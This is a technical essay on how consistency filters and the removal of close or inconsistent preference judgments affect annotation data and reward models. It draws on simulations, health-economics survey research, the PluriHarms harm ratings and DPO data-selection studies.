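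In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared each annotator's response times only with that annotator's other times, to try to allow for differences between people. This worked in simulations, but their reward model did poorly on MultiPref, and they concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset. They suggest this was because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which added to the recorded time. When they used agreement between annotators instead of time, their reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than a standard model on a separate benchmark. A company that wants to use response times should therefore record when the annotator chooses a response, before asking further questions.

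Response times are probably most useful together with repeated comparisons. If an annotator flips on clear items after a few seconds, haste is the likely cause. If the same person takes longer on the items where they flip than on others of similar length, those items are more likely to be near-ties. In the surveys by Jenke and King, people who answered in two seconds flipped about half the time, which supports the first inference. The second is less certain for long AI responses, because people may also slow down when a text is confusing or they are tired.

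## What a consistency filter removes, worked out

The simplest consistency filter shows an annotator every item twice and keeps the judgment only if the two answers match. Its effects follow from the lapse-and-precision formula. Unless stated otherwise, the annotator below has a precision of 1, never lapses, and gives a second answer that isn't influenced by the first. The probability of picking A is then p = σ(Δ) each time.

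### How the mix of items changes

Two answers match if both are A, which has probability p², or both are B, which has probability (1 − p)². The share of judgments that the filter keeps is therefore

p² + (1 − p)²

or one minus the flip probability. Suppose a company has 1,000 items, with 200 at each of five utility gaps.

| Utility gap | Share kept | Items before | Items after | Share of the data after |
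|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 200 | 100 | 13% |
| 1 | 61% | 200 | 121 | 16% |
| 2 | 79% | 200 | 158 | 21% |
| 3 | 91% | 200 | 182 | 24% |
| 4 | 96.5% | 200 | 193 | 26% |

The filter reduces the share of items with gaps of 0 and 1 from 40 per cent of the data to 29 per cent. A stricter filter shifts the data much further toward large gaps. If the company shows each item five times and keeps it only when all five answers match, about 500 items remain. Only a dozen of them are exact ties, and two thirds have a gap of 3 or 4.

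When each comparison is shown twice, though, half of the exact ties still pass the filter. It removes only some of the close comparisons, and the labels on the rest look like firm preferences.

### Why the remaining preferences look twice as strong

If 1,000 items all have a gap of 1, the annotator picks A 73 per cent of the time. On average, both answers are A on 534 items, both are B on 72, and the other 394 are flips. After the filter deletes the flips, A wins 534 of the remaining 606 items, or 88 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 88 per cent corresponds to a gap of 2.

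The same thing happens at every gap. Before filtering, the odds of A against B are p to 1 − p, which equals e^Δ. Among matching pairs the odds are p² to (1 − p)², which is the square of the original odds, or e^(2Δ). The probability that a surviving judgment favours A is therefore

σ(2Δ)

and a reward model trained on the survivors will learn gaps twice as large as the annotator's. If the filter requires k matching answers, the odds are raised to the power k and the probability becomes σ(kΔ). With three matching answers, a gap of 1 looks like a gap of 3.

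Taking a majority vote exaggerates the gap less than requiring unanimity does. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simple model in which several people label each item and the majority's choice becomes the training label. The exaggeration grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels per item. With three labels and a gap of 1, the majority vote gives an apparent gap of about 1.5.

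Doubling every gap leaves the responses in the same order, so the reward model still ranks them as the annotator does. But the size of the gaps matters, because developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving that penalty, so training moves the model further from the original than the annotator's preferences justify.

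The order stays correct only if the company filters every comparison in the same way. Suppose the annotator values A 1 point above B, and C 1.5 points above B. The company repeats and filters the comparisons between A and B, but collects single answers for C and B. The gap between A and B will look like 2 points, while the gap between C and B will still look like 1.5, so the reward model will wrongly rank A above C. Companies that repeat only a small share of their items, as most would to save money, could run into this problem.

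### Keeping both answers

The alternative is to count both answers as separate votes. On the 1,000 items with a gap of 1, A gets 1,462 of the 2,000 votes and B gets 538. The natural logarithm of 1,462/538 is 1.0, the correct gap. In a large sample this works at any gap, as long as the annotator's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Each flip adds one vote to each side, so deleting the flips doesn't change A's lead. If each matching pair counts as two votes, A leads by 924 votes with or without the flips. Deleting them shrinks the total, which makes the same lead look more decisive.

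Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about labels from several people. Training on every label recovers the right strength of preference and makes better use of additional labels than a majority vote does. But if people's answers follow a different curve from the one the model assumes, as they do when some clicks are random, extra labels per item eventually stop improving the estimate that uses every label, while the majority-vote estimate keeps improving slowly. The theory also assumes that everyone would rank the options in the same way, apart from random error.

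Keeping every label doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn small gaps. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models trained on all annotators' labels still predicted large differences in reward on items annotators disagreed about.

### Careless labels on clear items

The filter works much better on careless mistakes. Suppose attentive annotators always pick A on a clear item, but one annotator clicks at random a fifth of the time. Half of the random clicks land on B, so 10 per cent of that annotator's answers are wrong.

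If the annotator judges 1,000 such items twice, both answers will be right on 810, both will be wrong on 10, and 180 will be flips. The filter deletes the flips, which make up 18 per cent of the judgments. Of the 820 items that remain, 10 have wrong answers, or 1.2 per cent. The filter removes 180 of the 200 wrong answers and only 180 of the 1,800 right ones. On items with a gap of 4, where even an attentive annotator sometimes errs, it cuts errors from 11 to 1.6 per cent and removes 20 per cent of the judgments.

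The doubling can help when the annotator is careless. Random clicks give the worse response extra votes, so the annotator's raw answers imply a gap of about 2.0 when the true gap is 4. The filter doubles this to 4.1, almost the true value. This accuracy is partly luck, since a different lapse rate would leave a different error. On a near-tie with a true gap of 0.5, the same annotator's raw answers imply a gap of 0.4, and the filter doubles it to 0.8.

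On the careful annotator's near-ties, the filter deletes too many judgments for the errors it removes. With a gap of 0.5, this annotator picks the less valued response 38 per cent of the time. Filtering lowers that rate to 27 per cent, but deletes 47 per cent of the judgments.

Cleverer methods can't do much better on close comparisons if they have only one label for each. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider how well anyone could tell a faithful label from a reversed one when both are equally likely beforehand. Even someone who knew the true gap, Δ, would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 38 per cent for a gap of 0.5 and 1.8 per cent for a gap of 4. Finding every reversed label in a dataset requires gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that logarithm is about 9 for 10,000 comparisons.

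Luo and colleagues' own method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means the label counts in full, 0 means the method reverses it, and one half means it has no effect on training. They give a genuine tie a weight of one half. This avoids training on an arbitrary choice, but as with deleting the tie, the model never learns that the two responses are about equally good.

### When the same mistake happens twice

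The fall from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent depends on the two answers being independent. If the annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it on 30 per cent of the items, more careless mistakes will match, and about 4 per cent of the surviving judgments will be wrong instead of 1.2 per cent.

Shared mistakes are a particular concern when AI judges supply the labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether different judges make errors on the same items. Three leading models from different companies were each right about 92 per cent of the time on a set of 400 comparisons, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A label that two such judges agreed on would be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

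Asking more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten smaller, openly available judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. They estimate that even a unanimous verdict from all ten provides only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. One judge answering the same question twice may well repeat even more of its mistakes than different judges share.

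### How much a close comparison can teach

Statisticians measure how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity by its *information*. For one judgment and its own utility gap, the information is

p(1 − p)

The information a judgment gives about its own gap is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and about 0.018 at a gap of 4, so a judgment on an exact tie is about 14 times as informative. If a gap grows from 0 to 0.5, the probability of picking A rises by 12 percentage points, which a company can detect with a moderate number of judgments. If it grows from 4 to 4.5, the probability rises by only 0.7 points. After 100 judgments of each kind, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.2 for the tie and 0.75 for the item with a gap of 4.

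The expression p(1 − p) is also half the flip probability, so each judgment is most informative about the gap on the items that flip most. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an obvious item to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill. Market researchers have used the same idea to design surveys. *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs* (Huber and Zwerina, 1996) showed that questions can be more efficient when the options have similar utilities, provided the designer already has a reasonable guess at people's preferences.

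Random clicks do not reduce this advantage. When annotators click at random 20 per cent of the time, the tie gives about 80 times as much information as the clear item, because random clicks on the clear item hide the rare genuine choices of the worse response.

But the advantage can disappear when the company wants to generalize to other items. A reward model learns how much features such as brevity or accuracy are worth, rather than estimating each gap separately, and uses these values to score responses that nobody has judged. Shen and colleagues show that the information about a feature's value is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the responses on that feature.

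Suppose messages differ only in how much useful detail they contain, and each unit of detail is worth 1. A pair that differs by half a unit has a gap of 0.5 and gives 0.06 units of information about the value of detail. A pair that differs by four units has a gap of 4 and gives 0.28, nearly five times as much. A gap of about 2.4 would give the most information. Comparing a response with an identical copy gives none, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out.

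Near-ties can be informative when the responses are very different. The two messages to the landlord are close because the brevity of one offsets the dates in the other, so a judgment on them helps to show how much extra length a list of dates justifies. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, work out the best experiment for a similar case, with two features of equal value. It devotes 59 per cent of the trials to combinations where the features cancel out and each outcome is equally likely. As a general guide, they advise keeping the probability of each outcome between 15 and 85 per cent. They describe a probability of 98 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 4, as far outside the informative range.

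Non-attitudes also remove the advantage. For an annotator with precision β, the information about Δ is β²p(1 − p). Someone who can't judge two explanations of a tax rule effectively has a precision of zero, so their answers flip half the time, as they would on a real tie, but give no information about which explanation is better or by how much.

A company may also care only about which response is better. On an item with a gap of 4, a single judgment will be right 98 per cent of the time. With a gap of 0.5, it would take roughly 40 judgments to identify the better response with 95 per cent confidence, and choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

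A company that knew its filter had doubled the gaps could correct them by halving. For a careful annotator's exact ties, the corrected estimate would be as precise as one that used every answer, even though it used half as many items. On items with a gap of 4, it would lose about 96 per cent of the information, because the filter removes the rare flips, which are the main evidence that the gap is 4 and not 8. In practice the correction would be unreliable, since it would also halve the gaps that the filter had repaired for careless annotators.

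### Deleting items and annotators

Suppose four annotators judge each item, but only one sees it twice, and the company deletes the item if that person changes their answer. If all four have the same gap, the filter keeps the same share of items as in the table above and favours clear items to the same degree. But the other three annotators' labels are not exaggerated, because the filter didn't use their answers.

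If all four annotators see every item twice and the filter deletes an item when any of them changes their answer, it keeps only 6 per cent of exact ties and 87 per cent of items with a gap of 4. About 430 of the 1,000 items in the table remain, and nearly three quarters of those have a gap of 3 or 4. The filter also doubles the strength of the remaining labels.

Some companies delete items when annotators disagree with each other, which doesn't require anyone to judge the same item twice. An IBM team did this in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019). They asked people which of two arguments most people would prefer, and collected about 16 usable answers per pair. They kept a pair for training only if at least 70 per cent of the annotators agreed, which reduced about 14,000 pairs to 9,100. If all 16 annotators had the same gap, this rule would keep 8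 per cent of exact ties, 56 per cent of pairs with a gap of 1 and 97 per cent of pairs with a gap of 2, so it separates close pairs from clear ones much more sharply than asking one person twice.

The IBM team had already avoided many close comparisons by pairing arguments whose individual quality scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Months later, the team had 500 of the pairs that passed the agreement rule judged again, and the share of annotators choosing each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. This is a good result, but it does not show how stable the deleted pairs were.

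Deleting annotators, by contrast, changes whose preferences the reward model learns, since a limit on flips also removes careful people who find most of the pairs close. If everyone judged the same items, the mix of items hardly changes, and the filter does not exaggerate the labels on items that the remaining annotators saw only once. Toledo and colleagues removed annotators who failed at least 30 per cent of the test questions or whose agreement with others was too low. The second rule can also remove a careful person with unusual tastes.

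### Whose preferences count

Suppose 100 careful annotators compare the two messages to the landlord. Eighty-five are nearly indifferent but lean towards the short message, with a gap of 0.5. The other 15 strongly prefer the one with the dates, with a gap of 4. The table shows the results under four rules. Under the last rule, the company repeats 20 similar pairs and drops anyone who flips on seven or more.

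| Rule | Share of labels from the 15 | Share of labels for the short message |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers | 15% | 53% |
| Keep two matching answers | 24% | 55% |
| Keep five matching answers | 61% | 36% |
| Drop annotators who flip often | 65% | 23% |

Requiring two matching answers gives the 15 more influence but cannot change the winner, because each deleted flip removes one vote from each side. The short message's share rises slightly because the filter also exaggerates the lean of the 85. Requiring five matching answers changes the winner, because only about 9 of the 85 give the same answer five times, compared with about 14 of the 15. Dropping annotators who exceed the limit shifts the result further, because it removes about nine in ten of the nearly indifferent people and almost none of the others.

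Repeated answers reveal only the product of precision and utility gap, so they can't establish that the 15 care more and therefore ought to win. The gaps of the 15 add up to 60 and those of the 85 to 42.5, but the 15 may simply be more decisive. A company that wants to give strong preferences more weight should do so openly, with a rule it can defend, rather than as a side effect of quality control.

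A real filter can favour one side in the same way. In the harm ratings studied by Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, less consistent annotators gave lower ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Part of that correlation may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

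## What happened when inconsistent respondents were dropped

Health economists have argued for about twenty years over whether to delete inconsistent answers. They run *discrete choice experiments*, surveys in which people choose between hypothetical treatments or services. The choices are used to estimate how much people value features such as cost or risk. The task resembles preference annotation, and researchers fit much the same formula to the answers. Many of these surveys repeat a choice or include a *dominance test*, in which one option is better in every respect. Researchers often drop people who fail either check.

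### The case against deleting "irrational" answers

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, warned that deleting such responses may remove valid preferences, skew the sample and reduce statistical power. They also argued that random utility models, which allow for some variation in people's choices, may be able to accommodate these responses without deletion.

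Their first objection assumes that the tests misjudge some people. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, checked this by asking people to think aloud during a choice experiment. Some people whom the tests classed as irrational showed sensible reasoning in their remarks. People who chose an apparently worse option had often inferred something the question did not mention, such as that a more expensive test would be of higher quality. Others, who seemed to be saving effort by deciding on a single feature, did so because they valued that feature very highly.

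In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, a more recent survey, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues asked follow-up questions to the 34 of 201 respondents who had failed a check. Around 40 per cent gave reasons other than ignoring some of the information or using a shortcut. The checks may therefore have correctly flagged the other 60 per cent, and perhaps more, since people can invent a good reason once someone questions their answer.

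Colombo, Glenk and Rocamora-Montiel (2016), in *Analysis of choice inconsistencies in on-line choice experiments*, asked Spanish respondents to choose between farming policies with different costs, then to state the most they would pay for the best possible policy. In 263 of 1,116 choices, respondents had picked a policy that cost more than their stated maximum. The researchers pointed out these contradictions and invited respondents to confirm or revise each choice. Afterwards, 155 choices still exceeded the maximum.

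Colombo and colleagues conclude that such contradictions can considerably bias estimates of what people will pay, because someone who picks unaffordable policies appears not to care about cost. Deleting those choices would assume that the stated maximum is correct, but it may be the stated maximum that is wrong. The researchers note that people tend to state a lower maximum than their choices imply.

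There is also evidence for the second objection, that deletion skews the sample. In a Swiss survey on primary care, *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making*, 26 per cent of respondents failed a consistency test, and failure was more common among people with less education and lower health literacy. The researchers kept everyone so that the results would represent the population. Colombo and colleagues also found more contradictions among less educated people. Some of these people may have misunderstood the questions, which would make their answers less reliable, but deleting their answers leaves little evidence of what they want.

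Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, calculated how often people who understand the task can be expected to fail a dominance test by choosing the worse option. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even an attentive person does this 5 per cent of the time when the utility gap is 3. Of the 14 tests they examined, seven had fewer failures than the formula predicted, five had roughly the predicted number, and only two had more.

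This is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. The lottery experiments showed that people choose plainly worse options much less often than a basic Fechner model predicts. The expected rate is therefore probably too high, and respondents could have had some real lapses without exceeding it. A badly designed survey also produces small estimated gaps, which raise the expected rate further. For one of the 14 tests, the expected rate was 49 per cent, so even people answering at random would hardly have exceeded it.

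### Whether the estimates changed

Tervonen and colleagues reviewed 112 health-related choice experiments published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. Nearly half of the 28 excluded people based on the test. Ten compared their results with and without the excluded people, and none found a difference.

Surveys that repeated a choice have reported similar results. In *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, an Australian survey of 161 people, 23 per cent changed their answer. Removing them reduced statistical power but left the relative importance of each feature unchanged. The researchers kept everyone, because such tests may fail to detect real irrationality and deletion could remove valid preferences. In *General population preferences for cancer care in health systems of China*, 116 of 964 people changed their answer. Removing them made no difference either, but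 the researchers excluded them anyway. About 17 per cent of the 116 lacked confidence that they had understood their choices, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. This partly supports the exclusion, but the other 96 changed an answer without reporting any such doubt.

Inconsistent people could still want different things from everyone else despite these results. If 12 per cent of a sample value something 10 points less than the rest, removing them raises the average by only 1.2 points, which a small survey could easily miss.

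A single repeated choice also can't reliably separate careful people from careless ones. On a clear item, someone who clicks at random a fifth of the time still passes in about 80 per cent of cases. On a near-tie, careful and careless people fail at almost the same rate. Excluding those who fail should therefore hardly change the results.

Jonker, Roudijk and Maas reached a similar view in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, after trying both kinds of test in four new surveys. They call the tests unreliable and recommend the *root likelihood*, which needs no extra questions. To compute it, the researcher fits a model to all the choices, then takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to one person's choices. Someone who picks at random between two options scores about 0.5. But a careful person who faced only near-ties with a gap of 0.5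 would score about 0.52, so this measure cannot separate carelessness from close comparisons either.

Dropping respondents who always choose the same option may change results more than dropping inconsistent ones. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* describes surveys in which people choose between a longer life in poor health and a shorter one in good health. Very few people gave logically inconsistent answers, and removing them had a negligible effect. Removing people who chose the same option every time raised the estimated values by 0.14 on average in most versions of the survey, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Tests based on repeated choices would not have identified these people, because their answers would have matched.

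### The case for deletion

Deletion is easiest to defend when the answers were never sincere. *Identifying and Managing Fraudulent Respondents in Online Stated Preferences Surveys* (2025) concerns a health survey that attracted fraudulent respondents, whose answers should not influence health policy. Deletion is also more reasonable when a contradiction is extreme. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, which estimates how people in England value different states of health, removed 84 people and kept 912. Of the 84, 23 had given all ten health states the same value, and 61 had valued the worst state on the list at least as highly as the mildest one they saw. The second rule relies on a clear comparison, which an attentive person should rarely get wrong.

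In *Detecting, Non-Transitive, Inconsistent Responses in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Rezaei and Patterson (2015) deleted individual choices that contradicted a person's other choices in transport surveys. In a survey of pedestrians' views on roundabouts, removing 6.4 per cent of the choices raised a standard measure of model fit from 0.37 to 0.47. In a survey of companies choosing freight carriers, removing 4.4 per cent raised it from 0.24 to 0.30. They take the better fit and the changes in the estimates as evidence in favour of deletion.

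The better fit is not good evidence of carelessness, because deleting the answers that are hardest to predict would make the rest easier to predict even if everyone had been careful. A fair test would use both models to predict a new, unfiltered set of choices.

Dropping inconsistent respondents from the freight survey raised the estimated weights on cost, reliability, damage risk and rail transport by 19 to 28 per cent. A consistency filter would produce such a general increase by making preferences look stronger than they are. That effect does not as easily explain the change in the weight on security risk, which rose by 160 per cent, roughly doubling its importance relative to cost.

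Rezaei and Patterson suggest that the full data understated how much companies care about security, but the deletion rule could also have created part of the increase. The rule assumes which direction is better for each feature, such as a lower security risk. It counts two choices as contradictory if someone accepts one option but rejects another whose advantages over its rival are at least as great on every feature. Together, the two choices are evidence against the assumed directions, so deleting such pairs tends to strengthen the weights, whatever caused the contradiction. The weight on security was close to zero, so even a small increase would be large in percentage terms.

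### Annotators whose probabilities did not add up

The same difficulty arises in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, for which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) asked 60 online workers to compare images from two versions of DALL-E, an image generator. One version was given ordinary prompts, such as "ball on a chair", and the other was given the same prompts with the words in random order. The workers compared the two systems four times, seeing between one and eight images from each, without knowing that the systems were the same each time. In each comparison, they estimated the chance that the first system was better and, separately, the chance that the second was better.

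The two estimates should add up to 100 per cent. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky dropped anyone whose estimates added up to more than 110 per cent for any of the four pairs, along with people who were not native English speakers or had submitted answers more than once. This left 29 of the 60 people. In a separate experiment on stories, the language and repeat-submission rules alone removed 10 of 100 people, so the 110 per cent rule probably accounts for most of the 31 exclusions.

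The remaining workers preferred the images from ordinary prompts more strongly than the full group had. Scrambling a prompt should make the images worse, so the stronger preference is some evidence that the filter removed noise. However, the full group also preferred those images, and nobody knows how strong the preference should be.

The filter may also have selected people who were more certain. Suppose a worker sees little difference between the systems and answers around 50 per cent to both questions, but each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two answers will sum to more than 110 per cent about a quarter of the time, so this worker has a one in three chance of passing all four comparisons. A worker who is sure will give answers near 0 and 100, where there is less room to vary, and will pass more easily. Dropping undecided people makes the average preference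 stronger, even if they read the question carefully and understood it.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also found that, after filtering, it no longer mattered which of the two systems the question asked about. This follows partly from the filtering rule, which removes people whose two answers are both high. It keeps people whose two answers are both low, such as a worker who gives each system a 30 per cent chance of being better.

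Random answers can look like a preference after this kind of filtering. If workers picked numbers from 0 to 100 uniformly at random, about one in eight would pass all four comparisons, and their answers would average 36 per cent instead of 50. Readers might take that as a dislike of whichever system the question asked about. The symmetry in the real results suggests that few of the remaining workers answered randomly.

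The filter probably removed some people who had not understood the question and others who had no strong view. The method did not require the filter. In the story experiment, which did not use it, the workers' average estimates still matched all five results that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had expected.

### Filtering harm ratings in PluriHarms

In the PluriHarms experiment by Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering changed the results in a direction that nobody could have called right or wrong beforehand. Three AI models sorted the prompts that people had rated for harm into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated an *inconsistency ratio*:

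ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of ratings drawn at random from all that person's work

A ratio of 1 means someone's ratings within a theme are as spread out as a random selection of their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a high one as a sign of weak or missing ones. Most people's average ratio was below 1, and the averages varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

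The ratio does not use repeated answers, and it can penalize people for telling prompts apart. Suppose two people rate ten prompts. Five concern privacy, ranging from a question about a chief executive's degree to a request for help with stalking, and the other five are harmless. The stricter person rates every privacy prompt 90 and the rest 10. The more lenient person rates the two worst privacy prompts 90 and the other eight prompts 10.

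| | Strict person | Lenient person |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the five privacy prompts | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90, 10, 10, 10 |
| Variance within the privacy theme | 0 | 1,920 |
| Expected variance of five random ratings | 1,778 | 1,138 |
| Inconsistency ratio | 0 | 1.7 |
| Average rating of all ten prompts | 50 | 26 |

Both people might give the same ratings if they saw the prompts again. The lenient person still gets a ratio well above 1, because they judged each privacy prompt on its details.

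This could at least partly explain why the half of annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and why the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. Both patterns appear in the example without any inconsistency, because the person who condemns a whole theme has the lower ratio and the higher average. With milder prompts, the strict person might be the one who draws distinctions within a theme, and the correlation could be positive.

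The researchers also used a statistical model to divide the variance in 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators into three parts: 0.036 from differences between themes, 0.008 from differences between annotators, and 0.026 left over. Themes therefore account for about half of the variance and annotators for only 11 per cent. Some themes probably contain a wider range of prompts than others, which would raise nearly everyone's ratio on them.

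Although annotators account for a small share of the variation, a person's average ratio probably measures a lasting difference in how people rate prompts. Each person has ratios for about 23 themes, and averaging over that many removes most of the leftover variation. But the lasting difference may be in how finely people distinguish between prompts within a theme.

### How many harm verdicts changed

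To see how filtering would affect a typical small project, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly picked five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50. They picked from all the annotators, then from only the more consistent half, and then from only the less consistent half. Compared with the results from all the annotators, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half.

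The paper's headline figure of 18.6 per cent of prompts does not clearly follow from these two counts. If it refers to the 17 prompts alone, the dataset would contain only about 91. The two counts add up to 28, which is about 18.6 per cent of 150 prompts. If the figure was calculated that way, it combines the results of two opposite filters, and dropping the less consistent half changed only about 11 per cent of verdicts.

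The abstract also presents the gap of over 13 points between the two halves' average ratings as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are the same size, the average for everyone lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half raises it by about 6.6 points. The filter removes half of the annotators because it splits them at the median, although the paper's discussion describes it as removing "only the most inconsistent annotators".

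Some verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had dropped half the respondents at random. If 52 of 100 people rate a prompt above 50, more than a quarter of randomly chosen halves will have a majority the other way. The published analysis did not compare its results with random halves, so it is unknown how many of the 17 changes had nothing to do with inconsistency. Small panels are also unreliable when no one is dropped. When 60 per cent of people consider a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict 32 per cent of the time.

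Even if the filter caused all 17 changes, they would not show which verdicts were right. The stricter half may have recognised dangers that the others missed through inattention, or the lenient half may have noticed that some prompts on an alarming subject were harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce a better reward model.

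Showing annotators some of the prompts twice would help settle the matter. If the lenient annotators changed their ratings much more often than the strict ones, particularly on prompts where the harm was obvious, that would be a good reason to trust them less. If they gave the same ratings again, the filter would have removed people with a consistent but more permissive view of harm.

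## Reward models trained with and without close pairs

The PluriHarms analysis left open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. Several teams have partly answered that question by training models with and without close pairs. They rarely had two answers from the same annotator, so they measured closeness in other ways, such as a model's loss on the label, the gap between two scores, or disagreement between people. The memory study is a partial exception, because its researchers dropped slight preferences after a retest.

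Most of these teams also trained without a separate reward model. They used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. DPO gives each response an implicit reward:

implicit reward = b × ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

The developer sets the constant b. The gap between two implicit rewards replaces r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula. If training has doubled the probability of the short message to the landlord and halved that of the longer one, the gap is b × ln 4. When b is 1, the gap is 1.39, and the model gives an 80 per cent probability that an annotator will choose the short message.

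### Removing the pairs a model finds hardest

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of a preference pair by its DPO loss under a model that was not trained on it. The loss is 0.13 if the model's implicit reward is 2 higher for the annotator's choice than for the other response, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the reward is 2 higher for the other response. The researchers split a dataset in half at random, train a model on each half, and calculate its losses on the other half. They do this for three random splits, average the losses for each pair, and delete the pairs with the highest averages.

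Gao and colleagues tried this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs rated by AI judges, and on a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. They kept the easiest 50 per cent of the first and 60 per cent of the second. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, filtering UltraFeedback raised the win rate of Mistral-7B from 12.5 to 28.9 per cent and that of Llama-3-8B from 15.5 to 25.3 per cent. They acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. Adjusting for length shrinks the improvements from 16 and 10 percentage points to 12 and 7.

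The unfiltered DPO scores in that comparison come from another team's paper, so differences in training could explain some of the improvement. But Gao and colleagues also trained four models themselves, with and without the harder half of UltraFeedback, and including that half lowered the win rate by about 9 points. Ordering the easy pairs by difficulty rather than at random made little difference.

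A high loss could mean that the pair is close, that the label is wrong, or that the model is not yet capable of learning what makes one response better. To test for wrong labels, the team reversed the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of the Argilla pairs, and performance still fell when training reached them. This rules out only the extreme case in which most of those labels were wrong. If 30 per cent were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70 per cent wrong, and if the pairs were exact ties, reversing the labels would change nothing. In a better test, the team reversed only the labels that a separate reward model identified as wrong. This raised the two win rates by less than a point, so wrong labels are probably not the main problem, unless the separate model missed most of them.

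Gao and colleagues think the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained models of three sizes on growing shares of the Argilla data, adding the easiest pairs first. The best share was 64 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81 per cent for one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, much larger models could learn from nearly all of the pairs that small ones cannot use. The finding also suggests that many deleted labels are informative, since random labels should not become useful as the model grows.

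### Removing small gaps in reward

A filter can also use the reward model's scores. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (2025), Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on all their data, calculated the absolute gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. For the reward models, they used about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful response. The team then trained language models against each reward model.

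The table shows the share of 512 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the language model's answer to the one people had chosen in the dataset. Figures in brackets show the share of the training data kept.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset of large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
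| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best one, which inflates the scores for both kinds of subset. With Mistral, even a random 60 per cent of the data beat the full dataset by more than 4 points. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where choosing pairs with large gaps added 6 to 9 points. This is the clearest evidence that removing close pairs can help a reward model, since most other studies used only DPO.

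The team also checked whether small gaps went with inconsistent answers by having GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40 per cent of pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on more than half in the fifth with the largest. Its agreement with the human labels rose far more steeply, from under 50 per cent to 83 per cent. A small gap therefore seems to be a better sign that the human label is hard to predict than that a judge will answer inconsistently. In line with this, reward models trained only on pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than guessing.

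Lin and colleagues support the filter with a theoretical argument. If an annotator would choose A 60 per cent of the time, the ideal loss weights A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, but a single label gives all the weight to one response. The error is smaller on clear pairs, so they conclude that clear pairs are better training data. They assume, however, that the label always goes to the likelier response. If annotators choose B on 40 per cent of such pairs, the errors cancel out across a large dataset. Close pairs then make training noisier without biasing the model.

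### Keeping or selecting close pairs

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define closeness as the difference between the ratings that AI judges gave the two responses. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model did best when trained on the pairs with the largest differences and worst when trained on those with the smallest.

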